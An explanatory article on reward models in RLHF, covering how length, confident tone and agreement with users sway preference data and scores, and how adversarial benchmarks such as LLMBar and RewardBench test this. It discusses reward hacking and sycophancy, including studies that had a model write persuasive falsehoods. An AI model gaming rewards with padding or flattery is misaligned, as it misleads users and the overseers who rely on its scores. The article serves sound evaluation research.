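# Surface cues and adversarial tests of reward models

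## What a reward model is and what it means to fool one

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which stands in for a human reader's opinion of the response. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT train their language models to earn high scores from a reward model because people cannot grade every response produced during training. This method works only to the extent that the score reflects the quality of the response. Sometimes a wrong response scores well because it is long, neatly formatted, flattering or confident in tone.

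*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for reward models, gives a small example. It uses URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a publicly available reward model, to score three answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. A correct sentence explaining the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" scored 4.47, although it is false, since entanglement is a relation between particles and the cat illustrates something different. Adding a seven-word clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

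The error therefore lowered the score by 0.01, and the clause raised it by 0.19. The clause is harmless and some readers might welcome it, so the small penalty for the error is more worrying.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) designed URM-LLaMa-3-8B partly to separate real helpfulness from length. Their paper, *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, reports a score of 89.9 for it on RewardBench, an earlier test with 2,985 response pairs. The model estimates five attributes of a response and adds them up with fixed weights. According to its description page, *URM LLaMa 3 8B*, correctness has the largest weight, 0.74, and verbosity has a negative one, -0.33, so wordiness itself lowers a response's score. The model still ranked the long wrong answer first. The clause may have raised the estimate for complexity, which has a weight of 0.47, but we can't tell from the published totals.

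### From human preferences to a trained policy

Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the version OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. They started with GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict text, and tuned it to imitate answers that contractors had written. They used human preferences after this step.

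About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks up into preference pairs, which consist of the prompt, a response labelled better (the chosen response) and a response labelled worse (the rejected response). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the labels were a noisy record of quality.

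The next step was to fit the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took a tuned language model, removed the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into words, and trained the rest to put out a single number. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it, every item i has a hidden strength p_i, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If one writes each strength as e^r, where r is a score, that probability becomes σ(r_i - r_j), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z)). Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as making this loss small on average:

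loss = -log σ(r(chosen) - r(rejected))

If the two responses get equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response is 3 points ahead it falls to 0.05, and if the chosen response is 3 points behind it rises to 3.05. In words, the loss rewards a wide gap in the direction that the human labeller picked, and it punishes a wide gap in the wrong direction severely. Only the gap counts. One could add 100 to every score without changing the loss, so a score of 4.48 means nothing by itself. (URM-LLaMa-3-8B learned from numerical ratings instead of pairs, and its gaps do not convert into probabilities in this way.)

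The formula has no term for the reason behind a choice. Suppose that the longer response won in 60% of the pairs and that a reward model could use only length. It would minimise its average loss by scoring the longer response 0.41 higher, since σ(0.41) is about 0.6. The loss would drop from 0.693 to 0.673, which is a small improvement, but fitting the model would still produce it. Length reduces the loss less when the model can also recognise good content. The benefit disappears entirely only if length carries no information about the labels beyond what the model already gets from the content.

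The common measure of success is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into groups and found that reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out contractors with 69.6%. Both figures are close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between scores, so the correct sentence about the cat counts as a full success even though it scored 0.01 higher than the false one.

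Last comes the training of the policy, which is the language model whose behaviour the developers want to change. It writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in this case) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Here the sizes of the gaps do matter. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a KL penalty from the score:

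β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x, π₀ is the same probability for the model from which training started, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is large when the policy makes a response much more probable than the starting model did. It was meant to limit over-optimisation, the stage at which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

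RLHF is now only one part of this later training. Lambert places it alongside instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Reward models matter most where no such check exists.

### Four kinds of evaluator

A scalar reward model outputs one number for a whole response, as InstructGPT's did. URM-LLaMa-3-8B is also a scalar reward model, although it computes its number from several attributes.

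One can also do without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO for short, that trains the policy on preference pairs directly, with a loss of the Bradley-Terry form. The trained policy then contains a reward of its own. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) writes this implicit reward as

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

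which is the KL penalty from the previous formula in a new role. A response scores well if training has made it more probable than it was. The full expression has one further term, but that term depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. To use the implicit reward as an evaluator one needs both the trained policy and its starting model, as *RMGAP* (2026) points out.

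A judge is a general language model with written instructions to compare or grade responses. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. They tell the judge to consider the "depth, creativity, and level of detail" of each response, and a few lines later they tell it not to let length influence the evaluation. These two instructions seem hard to obey fully at the same time. Some developers train a language model specifically to judge, which is usually called a generative reward model. Lambert writes that generative models tend to score lower than scalar ones on tests of reward models, whereas the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes them as more robust on unfamiliar data. They may both be right, because performance on a standard test can differ from performance on unfamiliar data.

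The fourth kind, the process reward model, scores each step in a chain of reasoning. Its training labels can come from people, from other models, or, as *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) notes, from simulation, which uses repeated sampling to estimate how good a step is. One can then rank whole solutions by, for example, their average or lowest step score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that a policy can gain reward from step scores by writing wordy steps that contain no reasoning.

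Developers use reward models to train policies, to build or filter datasets, and for best-of-n, in which a language model writes n responses and the user receives the one with the highest score. Lou and colleagues tried their design in all of these roles. In one experiment, a language model wrote several responses to each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model ranked them into new preference pairs, and the language model trained on those pairs. Although the design had a good benchmark score, training on every pair gave poor results, and the language model even degenerated. The researchers blame responses unlike anything in the reward model's own training data. When they kept only the half of the pairs on which the reward model was least uncertain, the results beat those from a reward model made to match that particular language model.

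The effect of a flaw in the reward model depends on how the model is used. In best-of-n sampling, the flaw can only affect the choice among responses the language model already writes. When the reward model filters data, its errors enter the dataset and may affect models whose outputs it never scores. In reinforcement learning, the policy moves towards whatever scores well, so a response that was rare at the start can become common.

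### Surface cues, deceptive features and lies

A surface cue is a feature of a response, such as its length or tone, that can change without affecting whether the response is right or does what the prompt asked. A deceptive feature is a surface cue that makes a worse response look better to an evaluator. The seven extra words about quantum mechanics are a surface cue, and they acted as a deceptive feature when they appeared alongside the false sentence.

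Some real examples combine a surface cue with an error of content. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on making reward models more robust, lists bad answers that look good, many of them legal. Latin maxims that add nothing are purely a surface cue, because deleting them leaves the legal content unchanged. An invented court case has the look of a citation, which is a surface cue, but its falsehood is an error of content. Leaving out caveats makes an answer sound more confident, and also makes it wrong if the caveats were necessary. An answer that omits part of a legal test, also on the list, has no surface cue, only an ordinary mistake that is easy to miss.

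A response can have a deceptive feature without being a lie. To lie is to assert what one believes to be false, and a deceptive feature doesn't depend on the writer's beliefs or intentions. The padded sentence about the cat would have scored 4.66 whoever wrote it and for whatever reason. A bare false "yes" could also be a lie and have no deceptive feature. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness, meaning whether a model's statements were true, because they defined honesty by comparing a model's output with its beliefs, which they had no way to infer.

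Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high score from the reward model by means that do not improve true quality. Many writers use the term more broadly. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also applies it to programs that exploit the visible cases in a test suite and to systems that tamper with the environment where their work runs, and it advises against pooling the rates of such different behaviours. Surface cues concern the exploitation of a learned reward. In this sense, a high-scoring bad answer in a test set is reward hacking only if a policy has learned to write such answers because they score well.

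### When length deserves a higher score

Much of what makes an answer longer also makes it better. Lambert compares two answers to a question about sleeping well. An early language model gave one sentence about regular hours, caffeine and a dark room. A later style of answer runs to a page because it contains more information, including steps to take that night, daily habits and advice on when to see a clinician. Lambert also describes preference training as largely a matter of style, and people have legitimate preferences about style. A reward model that ignored layout and tone would miss part of what its makers wanted it to learn.

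A correlation between score and length across ordinary responses is therefore weak evidence of a fault. The evidence is stronger when the score rises with length while the useful content stays fixed, or when added length outweighs a mistake. If the wrong word had lowered the score of the sentence about the cat by a full point, nobody would object to the extra clause adding 0.19.

### From a failed test to a trained policy

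An adversarial pair is a preference pair built so that the worse response looks better. If a reward model scores the worse response higher, will a policy trained against that model learn to exploit the error?

Rearranged, the formula for the implicit reward implies that training a policy to the optimum under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), up to a factor that is the same for all responses to the prompt. With an illustrative β of 0.1, the odds of the long false sentence against the short true one rise about sixfold, while the odds of the short true sentence against its short false twin rise by only about 10%. In this example, training encourages padding far more than accuracy.

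The policy does not necessarily learn to write falsehoods as a result. The example lacks a fourth answer, the true sentence with the extra clause. If the clause adds the same 0.19 there, that answer scores 4.67, and the policy can get the whole bonus while staying correct. This flaw would probably make answers longer and leave errors about as common as they were in the starting model's answers. The policy would become less accurate only if false answers scored higher than the best true answers it can produce, and a test with a single true answer per prompt cannot establish that.

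A reward model that passes an adversarial test may still be fooled during training. Someone writing an adversarial pair tries a handful of responses, while a policy in training produces a great many and drifts towards those the reward model overrates, including kinds that no test writer thought of.

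## Surface cues in human judgement and preference data

Developers train reward models on people's choices between responses. If confident wording or length sways those choices, a reward model that predicts them well will also reward confidence and length. Much of the research on how people judge responses dates from 2023 and 2024 and used responses from weaker language models than today's, though researchers have since revisited some of it.

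### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under instructions that varied the tone. One instruction asked for answers "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" and another for authoritative, assertive and persuasive ones. Crowd workers, who couldn't see these instructions, marked each response for factual errors. The researchers then checked 300 responses themselves. The table gives the share of responses each group marked as factually wrong.

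| Tone requested | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers put the three tones in the reverse of the researchers' order, finding the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid 60 pence per pair of responses, and their median pay of over £13 an hour suggests that they spent less than three minutes on each pair.

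The researchers' own figures are rough because each percentage is based on only about 60 responses (300 spread over five conditions, two of which varied the complexity of the language). The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is therefore two or three responses. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Neither the small sample nor the difference in length explains why the workers missed so many of the errors in the assertive answers.

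In a separate experiment on 900 responses, one group of workers marked errors and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The raters may have missed the factual errors or noticed them and not minded, and a preference label doesn't distinguish between the two.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between perceived assertiveness and overall quality. They could not tell which caused the other, and better answers may sound more assured. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models evaluate deliberately flawed answers, and also report a bias in how they rated factual errors.

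### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, vote between two models' answers, and the site turns the votes into a ranking of models with the Bradley-Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a blog post from the group behind the site, added style to the calculation. In simplified form, the probability that model A beats model B becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A - s_B + γz)

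where s is the strength of a model, z is the difference in style between the two answers and γ is the weight of style, which the regression estimates from the votes together with the strengths. For length, z starts as the difference between the two answers divided by their sum. Twenty extra tokens (a token is a word or part of one) therefore count for 0.33 when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescaled each feature so that the weights could be compared.

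When LMSYS controlled for four style features in its ranking, length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

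The site's operator, now called Arena, later added emoji and tone to the list of features. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. In its post, Arena attributes this last result to some users asking a chatbot to insult them for fun, in which case a harsh answer follows their instructions.

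### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It's harder to measure than length, because users are often right and a good answer will then agree with them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in hh-rlhf, a public set of preference pairs from the AI company Anthropic. They took 15,000 pairs and had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. Each comparison gave a value φ of +1, 0 or -1. They then fitted a weight α for each feature to predict the human choice:

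P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the gap between the two scores written as a weighted sum of features. It predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, so these 23 crude comparisons were nearly as accurate as a model that used the full text.

No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, although an assertive tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also increased the probability. The agreement feature covered the user's preferences as well as beliefs, so it would include responses that aren't flattery, such as a vegetarian recipe for someone who mentions being vegetarian.

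A second experiment used only cases in which the user was supposed to be wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and prepared three kinds of response to each:

- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right"
- a correction with an explanation
- a persuasive paragraph in support of the misconception

To produce the persuasive paragraphs, the researchers told a language model to deceive people, sampled 4,096 responses for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The selected paragraphs were much more polished than ordinary flattery.

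They then rated these responses with the reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time. It scored the false paragraph above the bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the false paragraph, but on the hardest of eight difficulty levels the false paragraph still scored higher in 45% of cases. That level has only 33 statements, some of them debatable, such as the claim that we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic. The researchers concede that some of the statements they treated as misconceptions may be true.

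Crowd workers also compared the false paragraphs with the explained corrections, with five workers per pair, and were not allowed to look anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. These workers had not stated the mistaken belief themselves, so their errors show that people without expertise can fall for persuasive writing, which is a somewhat different weakness from enjoying agreement.

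Using the Claude 2 reward model for selection and training had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n selection reduced two of the three kinds measured, adopting a user's wrong answer and repeating a user's mistake. Selection with the same reward model left less sycophancy when an explicit request for truthfulness preceded the conversation. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, repeating users' mistakes and slanting feedback towards their opinions both became more common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't have been the only cause.

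Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revisited the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, accounting for whether the user was right. They used a language model to label the validity of users' claims in three preference datasets and to grade how far each response agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen response agreed more than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it agreed less. The Community Alignment dataset has annotators from five countries and was designed to study differences in values.

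| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The figures for hh-rlhf and Community Alignment mostly fit this conclusion. The Chatbot Arena figures fit it less well, because voters there favoured agreement more strongly when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter than when they were right about a fact.

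The word "weak" could also mislead. Many of the pairs were ties, and excluding those, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena. This figure isn't adjusted for length or other differences between the responses, so agreement may not account for the whole effect. But a feature that goes with 59% of choices is easily strong enough to affect a reward model.

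### Why a weak cue enters the reward

The earlier example of a reward model that can use only length has a general form. Suppose that annotators choose the longer response in a share p of the pairs. If the model scores that response higher by a gap g, its average loss is

loss(g) = -p log σ(g) - (1 - p) log σ(-g)

The slope of this curve is σ(g) - p. At g = 0 the slope is 0.5 - p, which is negative whenever annotators choose the longer response more than half the time, so the loss falls as soon as the model starts to favour length. It stops falling where σ(g) = p, which gives

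g = ln( p / (1 - p) )

For p = 0.6, the best gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The same calculation applies to bold type, flattery or any other cue. The best gap is zero only when p = 0.5.

Real datasets are close to this example. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites *A Long Way to Go* (2023) as finding that the longer response is chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. A reward model that could use only length would fit those shares by scoring the longer response 0.24 to 0.53 higher than the shorter one.

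A score gap of 0.405 fairly reflects the annotators' choices, since it corresponds to a 60% chance that they prefer the longer response. But best-of-n picks the response with the highest score, so between two otherwise equal responses it would choose the longer one every time. Wang and colleagues also note that reward models trained on such data turn the mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

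Rare cues can get much larger gaps by chance. Suppose a stock phrase separates the responses in only ten pairs, and the response with the phrase wins eight of them. The best-fitting gap is then ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, more than three times the gap for length, although a fair coin would land heads at least eight times in ten about one time in eighteen. Sharma and colleagues guarded against such flukes by starting from the assumption that every weight is close to zero. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes some of reward models' contradictory judgements to a similar problem, in which features predict choices in the training data but stop predicting them when the wording changes slightly.

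### What preference pairs cannot settle

More data would correct a chance correlation between a cue and quality, but it wouldn't help if the cue always accompanied quality. If every answer in a dataset used exactly fifty words per useful fact, a reward function that counted the facts would give every response the same score as one that divided the word count by fifty, or one that averaged the two. All three would have identical losses, and a million more pairs of the same kind would not separate them.

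A padded answer that spreads one fact over 200 words gets 1 from the fact counter, 4 from the word counter and 2.5 from their average. A tidy answer with two facts in 100 words gets 2 from all three. Only the fact counter scores the tidy answer higher, and nothing in the training data supported choosing it over the other two.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) state in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preferences, however large the sample, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. They add that two reward models can rank every pair of responses alike and still produce different policies, because the sizes of the gaps between scores affect training. For instance, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, the weight of the KL penalty.

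Real cues overlap less than words and facts do in the example, so some pairs will make it possible to separate their effects. The estimates can still depend heavily on which features the regression includes. When LMSYS left length out of its regression, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so the regression attributed to lists some of the votes it would otherwise have attributed to length.

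Preference pairs also record which response a person chose but not why, a problem that even perfectly varied responses would not remove. Crowd workers like those in the experiment on tone may choose an assertive answer because they think it is accurate. A reward model that scores assertiveness highly then predicts their choices correctly, so revealing the mistake requires labels from someone who has checked the facts, rather than more labels from the same workers.

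### Length and information

Some of the preference for length is surely a preference for information. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length only until repetition became a problem. People who liked length for its own sake would have had no reason to stop giving longer text higher ratings.

The experiment on misconceptions supports the same conclusion. The Claude 2 reward model preferred a persuasive falsehood to a bare "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time, but it usually preferred the truth when the correction included reasons. Both corrections rejected the misconception, so the 95% figure is probably due in large part to how little the bare denial tells the user, even when it is right.

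LMSYS makes a similar concession about its own method. The adjusted ranking does not reflect substance alone, because working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it better. When it does, a regression that controls for length takes away credit the model deserved.

This defence is much weaker for confidence. In the experiment on tone, crowd workers found about half as many factual errors in the assertive answers as in the ordinary ones, but the researchers found no fewer. Any extra trust the workers placed in the assertive answers was therefore not due to greater accuracy.

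Researchers can't tell from votes and ratings whether people prefer longer responses for the extra information or for the length itself, because the two nearly always occur together. To separate the effects of style and content, they have to change a response's style and keep its content fixed, as some have done by adding flattery or jargon to existing answers.

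## Hand-built tests in which the worse answer looks better

Adversarial pairs, in which the worse response looks better, test whether a reward model can distinguish quality from appearance. In one pair, a user asks what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The better response is a single sentence stating that there was an independence referendum. The worse response seems better informed, with a paragraph about Catalonia's location, language, economy and independence movement, but it never mentions the referendum.

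The pair belongs to LLMBar, a test of 419 pairs that has become part of several later tests. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built it because they distrusted the labels in existing tests, where human annotators agreed with one another only 63 to 66% of the time. In one pair they threw out, the instruction was to write a yes-or-no question. One response asked about lunch and the other about a meeting, and the dataset recorded the lunch question as better. To avoid such matters of taste, the researchers used only pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't.

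A hundred of the pairs are "natural", meaning they come from existing preference datasets. The researchers discarded pairs without a clear winner and edited many of those they kept. The other 319 pairs are adversarial.

### Making a polished wrong answer

The researchers made the adversarial pairs in four ways. The largest group, with 134 pairs, uses neighbouring instructions. For each instruction I, they searched the same dataset for the most similar instruction I' whose similarity was still below a ceiling ε:

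I' = the instruction J with the highest sim(I, J), subject to sim(I, J) < ε

The ceiling keeps the two instructions from meaning the same thing. A weak language model, LLaMA-7B, then answered I. The rejected response to I was the dataset's existing answer to I', written by a stronger model or a person. For example, one instruction was to find the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. LLaMA-7B answered 144, which the researchers corrected to 96. The rejected response explains how to find the surface area of any cube and gives the formula 6s², but doesn't calculate the area of this one.

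For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 was asked to write the second instruction so that a correct answer to it would closely resemble a correct answer to the first but be wrong for the first. In one pair, it changed a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" to one about "bigger fish to fry", and ChatGPT's answer to the new question became the rejected response.

The third method was to ask GPT-4 directly for a response that seems correct but doesn't help. This was hard even for GPT-4, which mostly produced answers that were either right or obviously wrong, so the method yielded only 47 pairs. The researchers wrote the last 46 pairs by hand, including the one about Catalonia.

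In the first two groups, the rejected response is often a good answer to a different question. A reward model could prefer it because it is polished or because the score depends too little on the prompt, and the result on these pairs would be the same either way.

Four ChatGPT-based judges then compared each candidate pair in both orders, giving eight verdicts per pair. The researchers kept only the pairs for which at least half of the verdicts were wrong, then read these pairs and corrected or removed faulty ones.

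A few of the remaining labels are debatable. In one pair, the user asks for a nickname. The chosen response is a request for an interesting fact about the user, and the rejected one is "Nickname". The rejected response is useless, but unlike the chosen one, it supplies a nickname. Such cases seem uncommon. Two team members who had not curated the pairs independently labelled a sample, and they agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs (95%) and 18 of 20 natural ones.

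### Scores on LLMBar

Zeng and colleagues tested two reward models from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating RLHF, one trained on human labels and the other on labels from language models. They also tested SteamSHP, a model trained to pick the better of two responses, and several judges. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent, and its last column is the unweighted average of the four adversarial groups.

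| Evaluator | Natural | Neighbouring instruction | GPT-4 instruction | GPT-4 unhelpful output | Manual | Adversarial average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, language-model labels | 68.0 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 59.6 | 26.1 | 31.1 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | 70.0 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 | 38.0 |
| SteamSHP | 63.5 | 23.1 | 26.1 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 31.1 |
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 37.0 | 32.0 |
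| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4, improved prompt | 96.0 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 |

The two AlpacaFarm reward models did worst when the rejected response answered a different question. Both scored close to chance when it was one of GPT-4's deliberately unhelpful outputs, which respond to the right question. This suggests that much of their difficulty was in matching a response to its prompt. Polish may still have contributed, because the off-topic responses in the largest group also came from a stronger writer.

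The improved prompt gave GPT-4 explicit rules and had it write two things before comparing the responses: up to three questions that a good response should satisfy, and its own answer to use as a reference. The rules alone raised its adversarial average from 73.1% to 80.8%. One rule is that a response should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for, which nearly tells GPT-4 which response to choose in the pair about Catalonia. Part of the gain therefore comes from telling GPT-4 which standard the labels follow, and a judge without that rule might reasonably value extra detail more.

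Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, helps language models with many tasks. But with the rules in place, asking GPT-4 for a brief explanation before its verdict lowered its adversarial average from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues observed that GPT-4 often favoured the better-looking response even more strongly in its explanations. Perhaps a longer response gives the model more merits to list. This result comes from short explanations by a 2023 model, so it may not apply to judges trained to reason.

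### The effect of choosing hard cases

A score of 31% measures accuracy only on the pairs that passed the filter, so it doesn't imply a 69% failure rate on all the candidates. Suppose a reward model judges 800 of 1,000 candidate pairs correctly, and ChatGPT judges fail on 200. If the reward model tends to make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, it might be right on 80 of those 200 pairs and on 720 of the other 800. Its accuracy would be 80% on all the candidates but 40% on a test that keeps only the 200 hard pairs.

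The candidates were not typical either, since the researchers designed them to mislead. The natural pairs are a better guide to ordinary use, and the AlpacaFarm reward models scored 68% and 70% on them. Even that set leaves out the many everyday comparisons in which neither response is clearly better.

Selection can't fully explain the low scores, however. A reward model that guessed at random would still score about 50% on the filtered pairs, because its guesses would be unrelated to ChatGPT's mistakes. The AlpacaFarm model trained on language-model labels was right on only 24 of the 134 pairs with neighbouring instructions (18%). This is good evidence that something in those pairs systematically raised the score of the worse response, but it doesn't identify the feature responsible, which could be length, fluency or the presence of an explanation.

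The filter also distorts comparisons between evaluators. ChatGPT's 32.0% is low partly because the researchers had selected pairs that ChatGPT got wrong, whereas they did not use GPT-4 in the filter. The natural pairs show that GPT-4 was the better judge, but the gap on the adversarial pairs exaggerates its lead. The AlpacaFarm model trained on language-model labels may also have scored lower because of the filter, whose judges came from AlpacaFarm too and may have made some of the same mistakes.

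### Chat Hard

LLMBar reached most developers of reward models through RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) presented in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. RewardBench's Chat Hard section consists of all 419 LLMBar pairs and 37 others, and 70% of the pairs in the section are adversarial. The Chat section has 358 easier pairs, many of which compare a strong chatbot's response with a much weaker one's.

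By 2024 some reward models did far better than those from AlpacaFarm. The best, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, was right on about 71% of the adversarial pairs. The table compares it with two others, again in percent. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat is a chatbot trained with DPO, and its scores come from its implicit reward.

| Reward model | Chat | LLMBar natural | Neighbouring instruction | GPT-4 instruction | GPT-4 unhelpful output | Manual |
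|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9 | 93.0 | 67.9 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9 | 91.0 | 31.3 | 39.1 | 76.6 | 47.8 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 57.3 | 71.0 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 46.8 | 71.7 |

Starling-RM-34B matched ArmoRM on ordinary chat and nearly matched it on the natural pairs, but it was right on fewer than a third of the pairs with neighbouring instructions. A developer who looked only at ordinary comparisons would have missed this weakness.

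Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, by contrast, beat ArmoRM by 16 points on neighbouring instructions but was barely better than guessing on Chat. Lambert and colleagues note that several DPO models did well on Chat Hard without doing well overall. If the worse response nearly always looks better, an evaluator can pass by preferring whichever response looks worse. A rule that always picked the shorter response would get the pairs about Catalonia and the cube right but would be useless for training a chatbot. High accuracy on an adversarial set is therefore convincing only if the evaluator is also accurate on pairs in which the better response looks better, and ArmoRM did well on both.

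### From pairs to four responses

By 2025 the leading reward models had little room left to improve on RewardBench. Its value to developers was also in doubt, because *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues replaced it with *RewardBench 2* (2025), which has 1,865 new cases. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, so they are less likely to have appeared in a reward model's training data.

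In five of the six subsets, each prompt has one chosen response and three rejected ones. The reward model has to score the chosen response above all three, so guessing gives 25%. The subsets test different skills:

- Factuality has responses with and without factual errors.
- Precise Instruction Following adds a constraint that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter u.
- Math sets one correct solution against three incorrect ones.
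- Safety mostly concerns requests that a model should refuse.
- Focus sets a relevant response against three that answer slightly different prompts, a method that the researchers took from LLMBar.
- Ties has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and has no strong preference among the right ones.

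Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Some of that drop must come from the new format, which has four responses per prompt instead of two. If a reward model with 90% pairwise accuracy reliably picks the right response on 80% of prompts and picks at random on the rest, it will score 80 + 20/4 = 85% with four responses. If it instead has an independent 90% chance of ranking the right response above each rejected one, it will score 0.9³, or 73%. The format alone could therefore lower the model's score by 5 to 17 points, depending on how much its errors cluster on the same prompts.

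Malik and colleagues suggest that developers may also have tuned their reward models to the first benchmark. The team found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for its own.

The table shows some 2025 results. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average at the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 are general language models used as judges. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B is closely related to the reward model that gave the higher score to the padded false sentence about Schrödinger's cat.

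| Evaluator | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Ties | Math | Precise Instruction Following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 76.5 |
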